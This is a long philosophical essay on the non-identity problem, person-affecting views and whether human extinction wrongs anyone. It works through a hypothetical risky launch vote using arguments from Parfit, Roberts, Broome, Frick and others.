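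Other philosophers appeal to Ruth's rights instead. *The Nonidentity Problem* discusses Kavka's example of a couple who accept $50,000 to conceive a child and hand it over as a slave. The child would not have existed without the contract and has a life worth living, but it is hard to believe that the couple did nothing wrong. One explanation is that they violated the child's right not to be a slave. Ruth's situation is close enough to slavery for the same explanation to apply. But this explanation implies that too many people act wrongly. If a couple who are already slaves have a child, knowing that the child will be a slave too, the child's right is violated in the same way, yet few people would condemn the parents. By the same reasoning, Ruth's own parents would have wronged her by having her in the only world they had.

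### Counting later people as the same people

Wolf rejects the claim that a bad launch leaves nobody worse off, because he thinks the puzzle uses too strict a notion of identity. If gene therapy changed the DNA in each of your cells and left everything else alone, you would still be the same person and would still owe the hospital for the treatment. So Wolf doubts that different genes at conception must always make a different person.

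Wolf suggests that we choose a notion of identity to suit our purpose. If a will leaves money to John and Mitzi's fourth child, it doesn't matter to the executor which sperm met which egg. A general description can also be enough to identify whom we owe something to. A man who rolls boulders down a mountain for fun owes it to anyone on the path below not to do it, and a hiker whose foot he crushes can complain because she was on the path. In the same way, Wolf would say, the voters owe something to the people who will live with the results of the launch. Those people are worse off in subjection than they would have been if the launch had been delayed.

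Parfit's example of two medical programmes supports him. One programme would treat a condition during pregnancy and save 1,000 children a year from a disability. The other would advise women with a temporary condition to delay conception by two months, so that 1,000 children without the disability would be born each year instead of 1,000 different children with it. Parfit thought the two programmes were equally worthwhile, although only the first would make any particular child better off. If that is right, it should not matter morally that the wait would replace Ruth with someone else.

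Parfit nevertheless rejected an idea much like Wolf's. He was the second of his mother's three children. If being the second child made him who he was, he would have been his younger sister had his mother not conceived him when she did. Wolf answers that Parfit need not believe this for every purpose, only that he and his sister would have had the same claims as a second child. But this makes it unclear what the new notion of identity adds. Ruth wants to know what the voters did to her, and telling her that "the people of her century" are worse off only compares her with a stranger who fits the same description. That comparison may be a good reason to prefer the wait, but it looks more like an impersonal reason than a harm to Ruth.

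If the judges accepted Wolf's notion of identity, a bad but survivable launch would again fall under Mill's principle. Extinction is different, because it would leave nobody for the description to fit. Wolf admits in a note that his view faces an unresolved problem when a choice changes how many people exist, and extinction is the extreme case of that problem.

The philosopher Melinda Roberts also thinks Ruth may be worse off, but she keeps the ordinary notion of identity and looks at probabilities. Before the vote, the chance that Ruth in particular would exist was minute, whether the launch went ahead or the judges imposed the wait. Call the chance *p* in each case, and suppose that Ruth's life would be worth 40 units of well-being in subjection and 80 in freedom. Her expected well-being is then 40*p* in subjection and 80*p* in freedom, so the launch that leads to subjection is worse for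 her. This reasoning exposes an error in the usual argument, which compares Ruth's certain existence after the launch with her unlikely existence under the wait. But for Ruth to exist after a wait, her parents and grandparents would all have had to meet and conceive exactly as they did, through a century of different history, so it is a stretch to say that the judges could have given her that existence.

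### Accepting that nobody is wronged

The philosopher David Boonin accepts the argument's conclusion. In his view, a choice does not wrong the person who exists because of it if their life is worth living and they could not have had a better one. He attributes our resistance to habit. People who are badly off because of somebody's choice have nearly always been made worse off by it, so we react to Ruth's case as if she had been too. He thinks we should stop trusting this reaction once we notice how unusual her case is.

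The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that philosophers have kept the difference in mind for decades and still think depletion is wrong. Similarly, someone can understand that the slave child in Kavka's example would not otherwise have existed and still be just as appalled by the couple's contract. That doesn't refute Boonin, since a mistaken reaction can persist after we understand it, as many optical illusions do. But he needs an independent reason to think this reaction is mistaken, and the only one available seems to be that the argument's other premises are more plausible than the belief that the couple acted wrongly. Many people won't find them more plausible.

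Even if Boonin is right, the judges could still find that a launch harms some people. He would deny that the launch wrongs Ruth, unless her life was worse than no life at all. But he would have no such reason to deny that a launch harms living children, or that a later launch harms Sam. Boonin also points out that real choices almost always affect people who do not owe their existence to them. The judges would have to argue from those people's interests, and accept that nobody would have a grievance about a damaged world centuries from now.

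### Testing the intuition in a game

Philosophers on both sides tend to assume that nearly everyone shares the reaction Boonin wants to explain away. In *No Harm Done?*, Kopec and Bruner doubted this because some of their students saw a moral difference once they realised that a choice changed who would exist. The researchers tested the idea with a dictator game, in which one player receives a dollar and decides how much to give to a stranger.

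In the ordinary version, 177 Americans recruited online each acted as a dictator, dividing a dollar with one recipient. In the other version, 176 people each had eleven possible recipients, one for each amount from zero to a dollar in ten-cent steps. A dictator who gave ten cents gave it to the person matched with that amount, and the other ten never learned about the choice. The recipient could not complain that the dictator should have given more, because a larger gift would have gone to someone else.

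Dictators gave an average of about 24 cents of their dollar in the ordinary game and 15.5 cents in the version with eleven recipients, a fall of about a third. The share who kept the whole dollar rose from 32% to 45%. In the ordinary game, 45% of players said that a dictator who gave nothing harmed the recipient, compared with 19% in the other version. Kopec and Bruner concluded that the non-identity problem might make people less willing to sacrifice for later generations, though they called their results only suggestive.

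The result has not held up well. Nasgowitz and Soto-Mota (2025), in *Do People See a Problem in the Non-Identity Problem?*, ran a larger experiment with 823 Americans. They suspected that dictators gave less because there were more possible recipients, so they added a version in which a computer picked one of eleven people at random after the dictator chose an amount. Everyone played all three versions in random order. Comparing only the version each person played first, they found no significant difference in the average gift.

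When people looked at all three choices, they gave 1.4 cents less in Kopec and Bruner's version than in the ordinary game, and 1.1 cents less in the version with a random recipient. The larger group therefore explains most of a small effect. It may not explain all of it, since equal splits were somewhat rarer when the amount determined the recipient, and 12% of people gave less in that version than in the random one. But most participants said that we can harm future generations, even after reading an explanation of the non-identity problem.

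Experiments like these can help predict whether an argument about later generations will persuade the public, and they can correct philosophers who exaggerate how widely others share their reactions. But they are weak evidence about Ruth, because all eleven recipients existed before and after the game, and the worst that could happen to any of them was to miss out on a dollar. Even a perfect experiment would show only what people think about wronging someone like her. In the vote, every adult already agrees to the launch, and the judges are asking whether those adults are right.

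## Deciding whether people who never exist can be wronged

Ruth exists, so she can resent the people who voted for her world, but if the launch kills everyone, nobody will exist in her century to resent them. The eight billion deaths in the same event make it hard to tell how much the absence of those future people matters, so philosophers often use an example in which humanity ends without anyone dying early.

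The philosopher Jonathan Glover imagined a drug that makes everyone alive happier but infertile. In *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition?*, Roberts (2025) assigns numbers to the lives in this example, with positive numbers for lives worth living.

| | Many people refuse the drug | Everyone takes the drug |
|---|---|---|
| **People now alive** | +8 each | +10 each |
| **Later people** | +10 each | They never exist |

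If everyone takes the drug, each living person gains two units, and humanity ends when they die. Roberts admits the example is odd because most people would be less happy in a world without babies, and a drug can't simply supply well-being. But the example leaves out the pain, early death and trauma that Finneron-Burns objects to in extinction. If it is still wrong for everyone to take the drug, the reason must involve the people who will never exist, or something other than what is good or bad for people.

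Parfit (2017), in *Future People, the Non-Identity Problem, and Person-Affecting Principles*, describes a case closer to the vote. In it, everyone chooses to live for a thousand years by a method that leaves them unable to have children. Parfit thought this would be wrong, and probably very much worse than letting humanity continue, given what our successors could achieve in the next million or billion years. But he granted that the opposite view is not obviously mistaken, because it is hard to see how something can be bad if it is bad for nobody.

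### Complaints and gratitude

One reason to think that the thousand-year people do nothing wrong is what Parfit called the No Complainants Claim, which holds that every wrong act wrongs some actual person, as opposed to someone who could have existed but never does. The claim allows people to complain about acts that left them no worse off, so Ruth might have a complaint. The dead might too, since a woman who breaks a promise to her late father may wrong him even though he will never know. But if everyone chooses a thousand years of life without children, nobody has a complaint, because the living agreed to it and there will never be anyone else.

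The claim fits a common view about having children. Pummer (2024), in *Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem*, describes two buttons, neither of which affects anyone who already exists. One creates Eve, who will have sixty years of happiness and no suffering. The other creates Zeke, who will have sixty years of suffering and no happiness. Most people think you may leave Eve's button alone but must not press Zeke's. This pair of judgements is the procreation asymmetry, which many person-affecting views are meant to respect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Jan Narveson's slogan for the first half, that we favour making people happy but are neutral about making happy people.

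The No Complainants Claim offers an explanation. If you press Zeke's button, he will be there to complain for sixty years. If you ignore Eve's button, she will never exist, and Pummer denies that people who never exist can have "ghostly" complaints. If an immediate launch killed everyone, the people who would otherwise have lived in the twenty-third century would be in Eve's position.

Parfit thought this explanation overlooked gratitude. If we create people whose lives are good, they will have reason to be grateful to us. Avoiding giving people reasons for complaint may matter more than giving them reasons for gratitude, but he thought this could only be a difference of degree. Someone who never did anything for anybody might give no one reason to complain, but we wouldn't think that person had done everything they morally should.

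Parfit also gave an example of an act that seems wrong although nobody can complain about it. Sarah knows that any child she has will carry a disease that has no symptoms until it kills them at forty. Most people think it is acceptable for her to have a child anyway, because forty good years are well worth having. Clare will have a child with the same disease if she conceives now, but if she waits two months she will have a different child, who will live to eighty. Most people think she should wait. Yet if Clare doesn't wait, she treats her child as Sarah treats hers, so if Sarah's child has no complaint, neither does Clare's. Parfit concluded that Clare's choice is wrong because of what she could have done for somebody who never existed.

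This is a good argument against the No Complainants Claim as a general rule. It is a weaker argument that Glover's drug is wrong, because Clare will have a child either way. Someone could think we should choose the happier of two possible people and still think we need not create either.

Parfit had known about this tension for thirty years. In *A Reply to Sterba* (1987), he recalls that he had once suggested explaining the asymmetry by assuming that an act can't be wrong if it isn't bad for anyone who ever lives. He then argued that we must give up part of that explanation, because it makes the non-identity problem impossible to solve. In the 2017 paper he promised to return to the No Complainants Claim, but he submitted the draft unfinished on 1 January that year and died early the next morning.

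### Burdens and interests

Finneron-Burns gives two main arguments that extinction does not wrong the people it prevents from existing. Beard and Kaczmarek quote both and try to answer them in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction* (2019).

In her first argument, wronging people means failing to take their interests into account. A contractualist tests a principle by asking what burdens it would place on the people who have to live with it. Suppose a principle allows us not to create a certain person. If we act on it, that person never exists, so there is nobody to bear the burden and nobody we owe a justification.

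The second argument, from Finneron-Burns, is that existence is a precondition for having interests, not an interest itself. A woman who loses her sight is worse off because she had an interest in seeing. Someone who never exists has no interests that could go unmet, so preventing their existence does not disadvantage them.

Beard and Kaczmarek reply that what matters to people is the kind of life they have, so nobody needs to claim an interest in bare existence. It would be wrong to create a life like Zeke's because of the suffering in it, whatever we think about existence itself. Similarly, what a happy life contains could give us a reason to create it.

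Finneron-Burns could answer that the two cases still differ, because Zeke will exist and suffer. He can complain about sixty years of pain without having an interest in never having existed. That seems right, but it relies on her first argument. So her case depends on whether people can have a claim against a choice only if they exist in the outcome we choose.

### Good for someone without being better for them

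Beard and Kaczmarek's main reply comes from Parfit's last paper, where he argued that being created can benefit someone. Many people disagree because they think a benefit must leave people better off than they would have been, and a person who had never existed would not have been badly off. Parfit answered that some things, such as football teams, are good only in comparison with others, but a friendship is good in itself. He thought a happy life can likewise be good for the person who lives it, even though its absence would not have been bad for them. Following the philosopher Jeff McMahan, he called this an existential benefit.

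Parfit's argument relies on people's confidence about misery. Suppose we cause someone to exist and suffer for fifty years. This is surely bad for them, even though they would not have existed to be better off if we had refrained. So a life can be bad for the person living it without being worse for them than the alternative. Parfit thought it would be indefensible to accept this about harms but insist that benefits require a comparison with the alternative.

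He used existential benefits to state what he called the Wide Principle, which holds that one outcome is in one way worse than another if it benefits people less than the other would have benefited people, even if they are different people. Clare's child gains forty years of life, but the child she could have had instead would have gained eighty. If we all chose to live for a thousand years without having children, this would benefit us much less than humanity's survival would have benefited the vast number of people who would have come after us.

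Parfit called the Wide Principle person-affecting because it counts only what is good or bad for people. Most person-affecting views also hold that an outcome can be worse only if some particular person does badly. The Wide Principle drops that requirement, so it gives the judges a reason against extinction that most such views don't.

Beard and Kaczmarek go further and argue that we may wrong people by failing to create them. When we decide whether people will exist, we choose between an outcome that is good for them, in which they have interests and are glad to be alive, and one that isn't. If we adopt a principle that rules out the good outcome, they say, we ignore those interests, which gives the people who would have had them a reason to reject the principle. Beard and Kaczmarek call the lost benefit a kind of harm, even though it leaves nobody worse off.

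This last step is the hardest to accept. Parfit thought it would be wrong to end human history by choosing the long lives, but his reason was that humanity's survival would do people so much more good, and he did not say that we would wrong those who never existed. A man who promises his neighbour a lift has to give her one, but he breaks no promise if he never makes one. We would owe a great deal to the people of the twenty-third century if they were going to exist, but it doesn't follow that we owe it to them to make sure they exist. Beard and Kaczmarek concede that their arguments would not force a contractualist to change their mind. They do show that a contractualist can accept that possible people have claims, which Finneron-Burns had seemed to rule out.

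Mill's principle would also have to be broadened somewhat to cover such claims. Deciding not to give a stranger a present does not usually harm her, however much she would have liked it. To coerce the voters on these grounds, the judges would have to treat failing to give someone a life as harming that person, while agreeing that it made nobody worse off.

### Why every act does not wrong the unborn

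Finneron-Burns raises another objection in a footnote. If possible people can object to not being created, almost everything we do may be wrong. For example, if a couple stay up to watch a film instead of conceiving a child, that child could object to losing a whole life.

Beard and Kaczmarek think there is a serious problem with the view that never existing is just as bad as having a life worth zero. On that view, failing to create a happy person would be as bad for them as taking away everything that made an existing person's life worth living. Beard and Kaczmarek instead treat a claim to exist as a different kind of claim from an existing person's claim to be better off. They can therefore give it less weight, so the large benefit of coming into existence might not outweigh a much smaller benefit to someone already alive.

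Giving possible people's claims less weight helps when living people have something important to lose, but it helps less when they have little to lose. If a couple have only a mild preference for not having a child, the child's claim must get very little weight, or sixty or eighty good years of life will outweigh that preference. Beard and Kaczmarek mention another consideration that may handle this case better. Many people think nobody should ever have to have a child they don't want, whatever the child's life would be like. A possible child could then have a claim that always loses to the parents' right to decide.

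The objection has a simpler answer for most acts. A new railway timetable prevents many particular people from existing, but it also leads to the birth of many others who wouldn't have been born under the old one. If both groups have equally strong claims, the claims roughly cancel out, and we can choose the timetable that gets passengers to work on time. Glover's drug is different because it brings nobody into existence. The objection is therefore strongest when a choice changes how many people will exist, as choosing extinction or childlessness does.

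McMahan describes the resulting dilemma in a paper that Roberts quotes. If the reason to create a well-off person is weak, the reason to avoid extinction is weaker than many people believe. If it is strong enough to explain why extinction would be so bad, people have a duty to have children far more often than most of us would accept. A large number of weak reasons might add up to a strong one, which would partly resolve the dilemma. But contractualists try to avoid adding up small claims, since they compare the objections of individuals.

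### Losses that may not count

McMahan thinks extinction would be the worst outcome that could realistically happen. He argues that this is partly because of the people who would have lived, and that they matter for their own sakes. Roberts disagrees with his conclusion but accepts much more of his argument than Finneron-Burns would.

In *The Morality of Causing People to Exist*, McMahan defines a possible person, relative to a choice, as someone who would exist in some of its outcomes but not in others. Roberts agrees with him that such people matter for their own sakes, whether or not they ever exist, and that a good life benefits the person who gets it. She goes further than McMahan because she thinks existing can be better for someone than never existing.

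One of her examples shows how someone who never exists can matter. A man could live alone at +10. He could instead create a second person and exploit her, leaving him at +12 and her at +1, or create her and treat her as an equal, leaving them both at +5. If he stays alone, he gives up the two extra units he could have had by exploiting her. The best explanation of why this is acceptable is that he would have treated her so badly, and that explanation refers to a woman who will never exist.

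Roberts thinks McMahan still needs another premise. Even if all possible people matter, it doesn't follow that all their losses do. According to her loss distinction thesis, a loss that a person suffers in one possible future, compared with another, counts against the first future only if that person does or will exist in it.

Roberts can accept both halves of the procreation asymmetry and still say that a happy child and a miserable child matter equally, because on this view a loss counts against a future only if the person who suffers it exists in that future. If parents decide not to have a happy child whose life would be at +10, she loses ten units compared with the future in which she is born. That loss does not count against the future without her, because she never exists in it. If parents have a miserable child whose life is at −10, he is ten units worse off than if he had never existed,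 and this loss counts in full because he exists in the future where he suffers it.

A defender of the thesis also has to explain why it is better for the miserable child never to be born, given that he won't exist to benefit. Roberts says that a gain counts if it reverses a loss that counts. Avoiding his misery is such a gain, even though he never exists in the future where it is avoided.

McMahan argues that if a bad life gives us a reason not to create someone, then by the same reasoning a good life should give us a reason to create them. Roberts replies that the reasoning is the same only up to a point, because the child with the bad life suffers his loss while he exists, while the child who is never created suffers hers by not existing. Assuming that this difference is irrelevant would be assuming what McMahan is trying to prove.

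Sterba complained that Parfit's early explanation of the asymmetry merely restated it. One could make a similar complaint about Roberts, because someone who doubts that it is permissible not to create happy people will also doubt that losses from never existing don't count. But Roberts aims only to show that McMahan's explanation of why extinction is bad is incomplete unless he can refute her thesis, and she seems to be right about that.

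Roberts also has an example that supports the thesis. You are holding a bobcat kitten and could rescue it from something horrible. If you abandon it, you can't make up for that by arranging for a different, happy kitten to come into existence, or even twenty. But we might well forgive you for abandoning it to rescue twenty other kittens. So a loss to a kitten who never exists does not seem to count in the same way as a loss to one who does. Roberts uses the example against people who, like Beard and Kaczmarek, give such losses reduced weight. If twenty new kittens aren't enough, she asks, would thirty or forty be? This is a fair question, but people who can't give an exact number might still believe that the whole future of a species is enough.

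### A planet of mostly happy people

McMahan's other argument is about whether to settle a distant planet. If we do, a great many people will have lives at +10, but a smaller number are statistically certain to have lives at −10. If happy lives give us no reason to create people and miserable lives give us a reason not to, then only the miserable lives seem to count and settling the planet would be wrong, which hardly anyone believes. The same reasoning may also imply that it is wrong to continue the human race, since any long future will include some people whose lives are terrible.

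Roberts answers that settling the planet is permissible because, before we choose, each possible settler has a high chance of a very good life and a low chance of a miserable one. Parents may sometimes take a gamble like that for a child who already exists. If the child's life will otherwise be worth zero, they may choose something that will very probably make it much better, despite a small risk of making it worse than nothing.

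This preserves the permission to settle the planet, but Roberts accepts that settling it has a worse outcome than leaving it empty, because the misery is the only thing that counts against either outcome. The same ranking would seem to apply to Earth. If we set aside everyone now alive, a future with billions of happy people and a few wretched ones would be worse than a future with nobody in it, although we would be permitted to create those people. Many people will think that a theory with this result is mistaken.

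Pummer reaches a similar verdict about the planet by distinguishing two kinds of reason. Suppose you can stop a boulder from crushing a stranger only by putting your own legs in its path. The stranger's life gives you a requiring reason to act, which means it would normally be wrong not to. The loss of your legs gives you a permitting reason not to act, which makes it acceptable to let the stranger die but doesn't oblige you to.

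In Pummer's view, the suffering in a possible life is a requiring reason not to create it, and the happiness in it is a permitting reason to create it. So parents may have a child who will have sixty happy years and six months of suffering, or decide not to. Pummer thinks that we may likewise populate a distant planet with billions of very happy people even if one of them will be slightly miserable. He denies that the happiness of possible people is a source of moral pressure to avoid extinction, but allows that such pressure could come from other sources.

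### Puzzles about whom to create

Person-affecting views of this sort also have to say what we should do when we can choose between possible people. Thornley sorts them into narrow and wide views and argues that both get into trouble. Suppose you can create Amy with a life worth 1 or Bobby with a life worth 100. On a narrow view, you may create either. On a wide view, you must create Bobby. (Parfit's Wide Principle also favours Bobby, but unlike these views it counts in favour of creating him rather than nobody.)

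The trouble for narrow views comes when we add a third option, in a case called Expanded Non-Identity.

| | Amy | Bobby |
|---|---|---|
| **Option 1** | 1 | Never exists |
| **Option 2** | Never exists | 100 |
| **Option 3** | 10 | 10 |

If option 1 is still permissible, you may create Amy with a life worth 1 when option 3 would have given her a life worth 10 and Bobby a good life too, with nobody worse off. If option 3 is permissible, you may give Bobby a life worth 10 when option 2 would have given him one worth 100, just to create Amy with a mediocre life. The remaining possibility is that only option 2 is permissible. But on a narrow view, you were free to create Amy with a life worth 1 when options 1 and 2 were the only ones. So adding option 3, which it would be wrong to choose, has made option 1 wrong.

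In an old story, the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser is offered apple or blueberry pie and orders apple. When the waiter returns to say there is also cherry, Morgenbesser switches to blueberry. The third answer seems to imply that morality works the same way, so that adding a third option can change which of the original two we should choose.

Defenders of narrow views can reasonably reply that choosing between people is different from choosing between pies. We learn nothing about apple or blueberry pie when cherry becomes available, but Amy gains a complaint when option 3 does. If you now create her at 1, she can say that you could have given her 10. If you choose option 3, Bobby can say that you could have given him 100. Only option 2 leaves nobody with a complaint, because Bobby has the best life available to him and Amy doesn't exist. Anyone who thinks that complaints decide what is wrong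 shouldn't find this very surprising. It is still strange that someone could take away one of your permissible choices by offering you an impermissible one, but this is probably the least objectionable of the three answers.

Wide views avoid this problem because they don't allow you to create Amy at 1 instead of Bobby at 100. They run into difficulty in a case called Two-Shot Non-Identity, where you make the decision in two stages.

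| | If you say yes | If you say no |
|---|---|---|
| **First choice** | Amy exists at 1 | Amy never exists |
| **Second choice** | Bobby exists at 100 | Bobby never exists |

A person-affecting view does not require you to create happy people, and it allows you to create someone with a life worth living, so you may choose either option in each choice taken separately. But if you create Amy and then decline to create Bobby, you get the same result that a wide view forbids when you have to choose between them.

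Suppose you make each choice with a lever. Pulling the left lever creates Amy, and pulling the right lever prevents Bobby's existence. If the levers are tied together, you can only pull both or neither, so you are choosing between Amy and Bobby, and it is wrong to pull both. A permissive wide view allows you to pull both when the levers are not tied together, even though the result is the same.

A restrictive wide view forbids you to pull both levers in either case. But what you may do now depends on your past choices. If a friend asked you whether to have a child, you would need to know her earlier decisions before you could answer. On this view, if she already had a child with a worse life than this one would have, she must have this one. If she once turned down the chance to have an even happier child, she must not have this one, however wonderful its life would be.

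Some wide views try to avoid both results by making the verdicts depend on what your friend foresaw or intended when she made her earlier decision. That makes the verdicts easier to accept, but it can't remove the problem. Suppose it makes no moral difference whether the levers are tied together or what you did in the past. It is wrong to pull both levers when they are tied, so it is also wrong to pull both when they aren't. It is therefore wrong to pull the right lever after pulling the left one, and since the past makes no difference, it is wrong to pull the right lever even if you never pulled the left. But pulling the right lever only prevents Bobby's existence, so you have a duty to create a happy person, which person-affecting views deny.

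One reply is that what you may do depends on which options are still open. If you create Amy while you could still create Bobby, you ought to commit to creating him too. If you didn't, your mistake was failing to commit then, and you are now free not to create Bobby. Parfit describes a similar case, in which a traveller is stranded in the desert and his only hope is a driver who will take him to town if he can be trusted to pay on arrival. The traveller needs to bind himself to pay, even though he would gain nothing by paying once he got there.

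But the traveller binds himself for his own good, and it is harder to say for whose good you would be binding yourself. Committing yourself to create Bobby does nothing for Amy. If it is good for Bobby in a way that can oblige you, it seems to follow that you should also create him when he is the only candidate.

Another reply is that creating only Amy shows a careless attitude. If Amy and Bobby could discuss the matter beforehand, without knowing who would get which life, they might ask you to create both, neither, or only the happier one, but they would never ask you to create only the person with a life worth 1. This is a plausible criticism of somebody who could easily have done better. But it may show only that they are to blame for their indifference, and defenders of a wide view have to say which acts are wrong.

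Suppose you could create a person who would have sixty years of happiness and six months of suffering, another who would have sixty years of happiness and no suffering, or nobody. On Pummer's view, the first person's suffering is a requiring reason not to create her. Her happiness is enough to permit creating her instead of nobody, but not instead of the second person, who would be just as happy. So it is wrong to choose the first person when you could choose the second, even though you need not create anyone. This view condemns some non-identity choices without giving up the asymmetry, but it applies less directly when neither person would suffer and one would have fewer happy years.

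Puzzles like these make it harder to be confident that possible happiness never creates a duty, but they don't show that we wrong people by failing to create them. Even if you have a duty to create Bobby, you might not owe that duty to Bobby, just as a duty to preserve a painting is not owed to the painting.

### The claims of the never-born in the vote

Suppose the launch will happen today and will either kill everyone at once or go well. If we set aside children and pregnancies, every living person has agreed to it, and only merely possible people could have a claim against it.

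If Finneron-Burns is right, the launch does not wrong the people it would prevent from existing. Roberts would agree that their losses do not count against extinction, although she thinks the losses are real and the people matter. On either view, the judges may not block the launch for those people's sake.

Pummer also thinks that the happiness of later people can't oblige the judges to act, but he leaves open whether it would permit them to. Thornley calls views like his "soft". On a soft view, creating people with good enough lives can be permissible even if it makes existing people worse off. A hard view forbids this. If a man could ensure humanity's survival by scratching his finger, and everyone now alive would have a wonderful life either way, a hard view would forbid the scratch, provided that only people's welfare was at stake. That is very difficult to believe, so a soft view seems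 preferable. The judges might then be free to impose the wait on people who would lose by it. But a reason that only makes it permissible to impose a loss is a weak basis for coercing billions of adults, and it doesn't show that failing to create later people is harm to others.

Beard and Kaczmarek would give people who are never born claims of their own, but it is less clear that these would be strong enough to stop the launch. Waiting also prevents people from existing, because different people would be born after a successful early launch. But waiting raises the chance that there will be any later people from 90% to 95%. Suppose a particular possible woman would have a one-in-a-trillion chance of being born if humanity survived, whichever option the judges chose. The launch would reduce her overall chance of existing by five in a hundred trillion. An eighty-year-old voter, who would probably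 die during the wait, has a far stronger objection to waiting than the possible woman has to the launch.

Kumar's way of assessing risks to later people in general would not strengthen the possible woman's claim, because it leaves out any interest in existing. Beard and Kaczmarek report Finneron-Burns's reason for leaving it out, which is that anyone in the position of a twenty-third-century person already exists, so non-existence can't be one of the risks they face.

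A contractualist could instead add together the tiny claims of an enormous number of possible people. Scanlon's theory is designed to prevent this by letting people reject a principle only for reasons that apply to them as individuals. Without that restriction, the combined claims of people who are never born could be very strong, but other small claims could also add up to outweigh one person's large claim, which contractualists want to avoid.

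Parfit's Wide Principle lets us count benefits to different people together, without identifying anyone who would lose by the launch. If humanity's future would be long and good, the extra chance of survival could make waiting much better overall, even after we count the voters who would die waiting. The judges would then have a reason to block the launch based on what is good for people, though they still couldn't say whom they were protecting.

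## Weighing reasons against extinction that name no victim

Even if nobody can wrong people who never exist, the judges may feel that letting humanity end would be terrible. They would then need reasons that don't depend on anyone's complaint. Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, helps to locate such reasons by separating Going Extinct, the process in which people die out, from Being Extinct, the condition that follows. People can object to the process without objecting to the condition, just as someone may fear the pain of dying without minding the thought of being dead.

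Torres uses this distinction to sort views about extinction. On equivalence views, extinction is bad only to the extent that Going Extinct is bad. On further-loss views, Being Extinct is also bad, because of everything that will never happen. Pro-extinctionists think that Being Extinct would be better than continuing to exist, though almost none of them favour killing people to bring it about.

Equivalence theorists and further-loss theorists disagree about whether a peaceful extinction would be bad. Torres, who holds an equivalence view with some qualifications, imagines a superintelligence that persuades everyone to stop having children, so that humanity dies out over 120 years. If it uses good arguments and nobody acts under pressure, an equivalence theorist has nothing to object to, whereas a further-loss theorist sees an enormous tragedy. They also disagree about Parfit's claim that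 the difference between a war that kills 99% of humanity and a war that kills everyone is much greater than the difference between peace and the smaller war. For an equivalence theorist, the last 1% of deaths is much like any other 1%, except perhaps that people who know the whole world is ending can't comfort one another in the usual ways.

An equivalence theorist on the court could count only the deaths of children and other third parties against extinction, since the voters have accepted the risk to themselves. Anyone who thinks there is more to count has to identify a further loss and explain why it matters when nobody is left to suffer it.

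### Additional lives

The most obvious further loss is the happiness of all the people who would have lived. The philosopher Johann Frick, in a 2017 article on the survival of humanity, examines an argument of this kind before proposing an alternative. He calls it the argument from additional lives, and it goes roughly as follows:

1. The longer humanity survives, the more people will ever live.
2. On the whole, those people will have lives worth living.
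3. Other things being equal, it is better if more people with lives worth living ever exist, and we have a moral reason to bring this about.
4. So we have a moral reason to make sure that humanity survives.

The first premise is little more than arithmetic, but the second is a forecast that may depend on more than people's lives. Mogensen, in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, mentions that minds might one day run on computers, and that humans could come to regard those minds mainly as tools. He also points out that someone can be confident that survival is good without knowing how good it is, and how good it is may determine how much weight to put on reducing the risk of extinction.

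Most of the dispute is about the third premise. Finneron-Burns, in *‘Humanity’*, discusses a problem from Frick that compares two possible histories. In one, trillions of happy people all live in the same century, spread over thousands of planets, and humanity then dies out. In the other, the same number of equally happy people live one generation after another for millions of years. If our reason for avoiding extinction is to create more happy people, the short, crowded history is no worse than the long one. Frick thinks a reason to make humanity last longer should not also be a reason to make it more numerous at any one time.

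That seems right about what most people want when they hope humanity will survive. Few of them would feel better about extinction in 2100 if a few trillion extra people lived before then. But the example doesn't refute the third premise, since additional lives and a long history could both be good. Refuting it would require showing that additional lives are not good at all.

### Whether adding a happy person is neutral

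Many people think that adding a happy person to the world makes it neither better nor worse. The philosopher John Broome calls this the intuition of neutrality. It resembles the half of the procreation asymmetry that permits couples to remain childless, but it concerns how good outcomes are rather than what we may do. If the intuition is correct, the absence of later people doesn't make extinction worse, however many there would have been.

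Broome shows that "neutral" is hard to define here. He compares three populations, using numbers to measure how well each person's life goes.

| | First person | Second person | Third person | Fourth person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Population A** | 5 | 3 | 5 | Never exists |
| **Population B** | 5 | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| **Population C** | 5 | 3 | 5 | 5 |

C is better than B, because the same people exist in both and one of them is better off in C. If "neutral" means "equally good", then A and B are equally good, because B differs from A only by the addition of a person whose life is worth living. A and C are equally good for the same reason. B and C must then be equally good, which contradicts C being better than B.

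Frick replies that "neutral" can instead mean unrankable. Perhaps A is neither better nor worse than B, nor exactly as good. For example, you might be unable to rank a week in Rome against a week in the mountains. A free breakfast at the hotel in Rome would make that trip better, but you might still be unable to rank it against the mountains. In the same way, C can be better than B while neither can be ranked against A.

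This answers Broome's first argument, but he also argues that this sort of neutrality is greedy. Take a population D, in which the four lives are worth 5, 3, 4 and 5. Compared with A, the third person has lost a unit and a new person exists. If adding people counts for nothing, D should be worse than A. But D also seems better than B, since the third person has one unit less and the fourth has two more. If D is better than B and worse than A, then B is worse than A. Frick's reply was that A and B can't be ranked, so he can't say that D is worse than A. Adding a person was supposed to have no effect, but here it has cancelled out a loss to an existing person.

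The judges would face this problem on a large scale. An early launch and a late one would probably lead to different numbers of people, even if both went well. If such differences can cancel out losses, the judges might be unable to say that the late launch had the worse outcome, even though 1.2 billion people died waiting for it. The intuition of neutrality was attractive because it kept attention on people who exist, but here it would make their deaths count for less.

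A defender of neutrality could answer that the third person still has a complaint about losing a unit, whether or not we can rank the two populations. It would be odd if his loss stopped mattering because a stranger was born. This is probably the best answer for someone who thinks morality is mostly about what we owe to people. In the vote, however, it supports only the claims of the people who would die during the wait.

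Broome gives up the intuition. He thinks there is a level of well-being at which adding a person is neutral, and that adding anyone above that level makes the world better. The argument from additional lives then succeeds if most future people would live above the level, but its defenders have to say where the level is. If it is zero, a vast number of barely tolerable lives could be better than a smaller number of wonderful ones. If it is high, adding many people who would be glad to be alive would make the world worse.

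### The value of humanity itself

Frick himself wants humanity to survive because he thinks it has final value, meaning that it is valuable for its own sake. He has in mind things like our capacities for language and rational thought, our responsiveness to moral reasons, our art and science, and our sense of history. This reason doesn't depend on counting lives. The right response to something with final value may be to cherish and protect it, and we can do that without wanting more of it. As Finneron-Burns observes, someone who wants to preserve the Great Sphinx of Giza needn't want to build another.

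This explains why we might prefer a long history to a crowded one. It also fits Glover's infertility drug example better than the argument from additional lives does, because we can regret the end of humanity without thinking that every childless couple has deprived the world of something.

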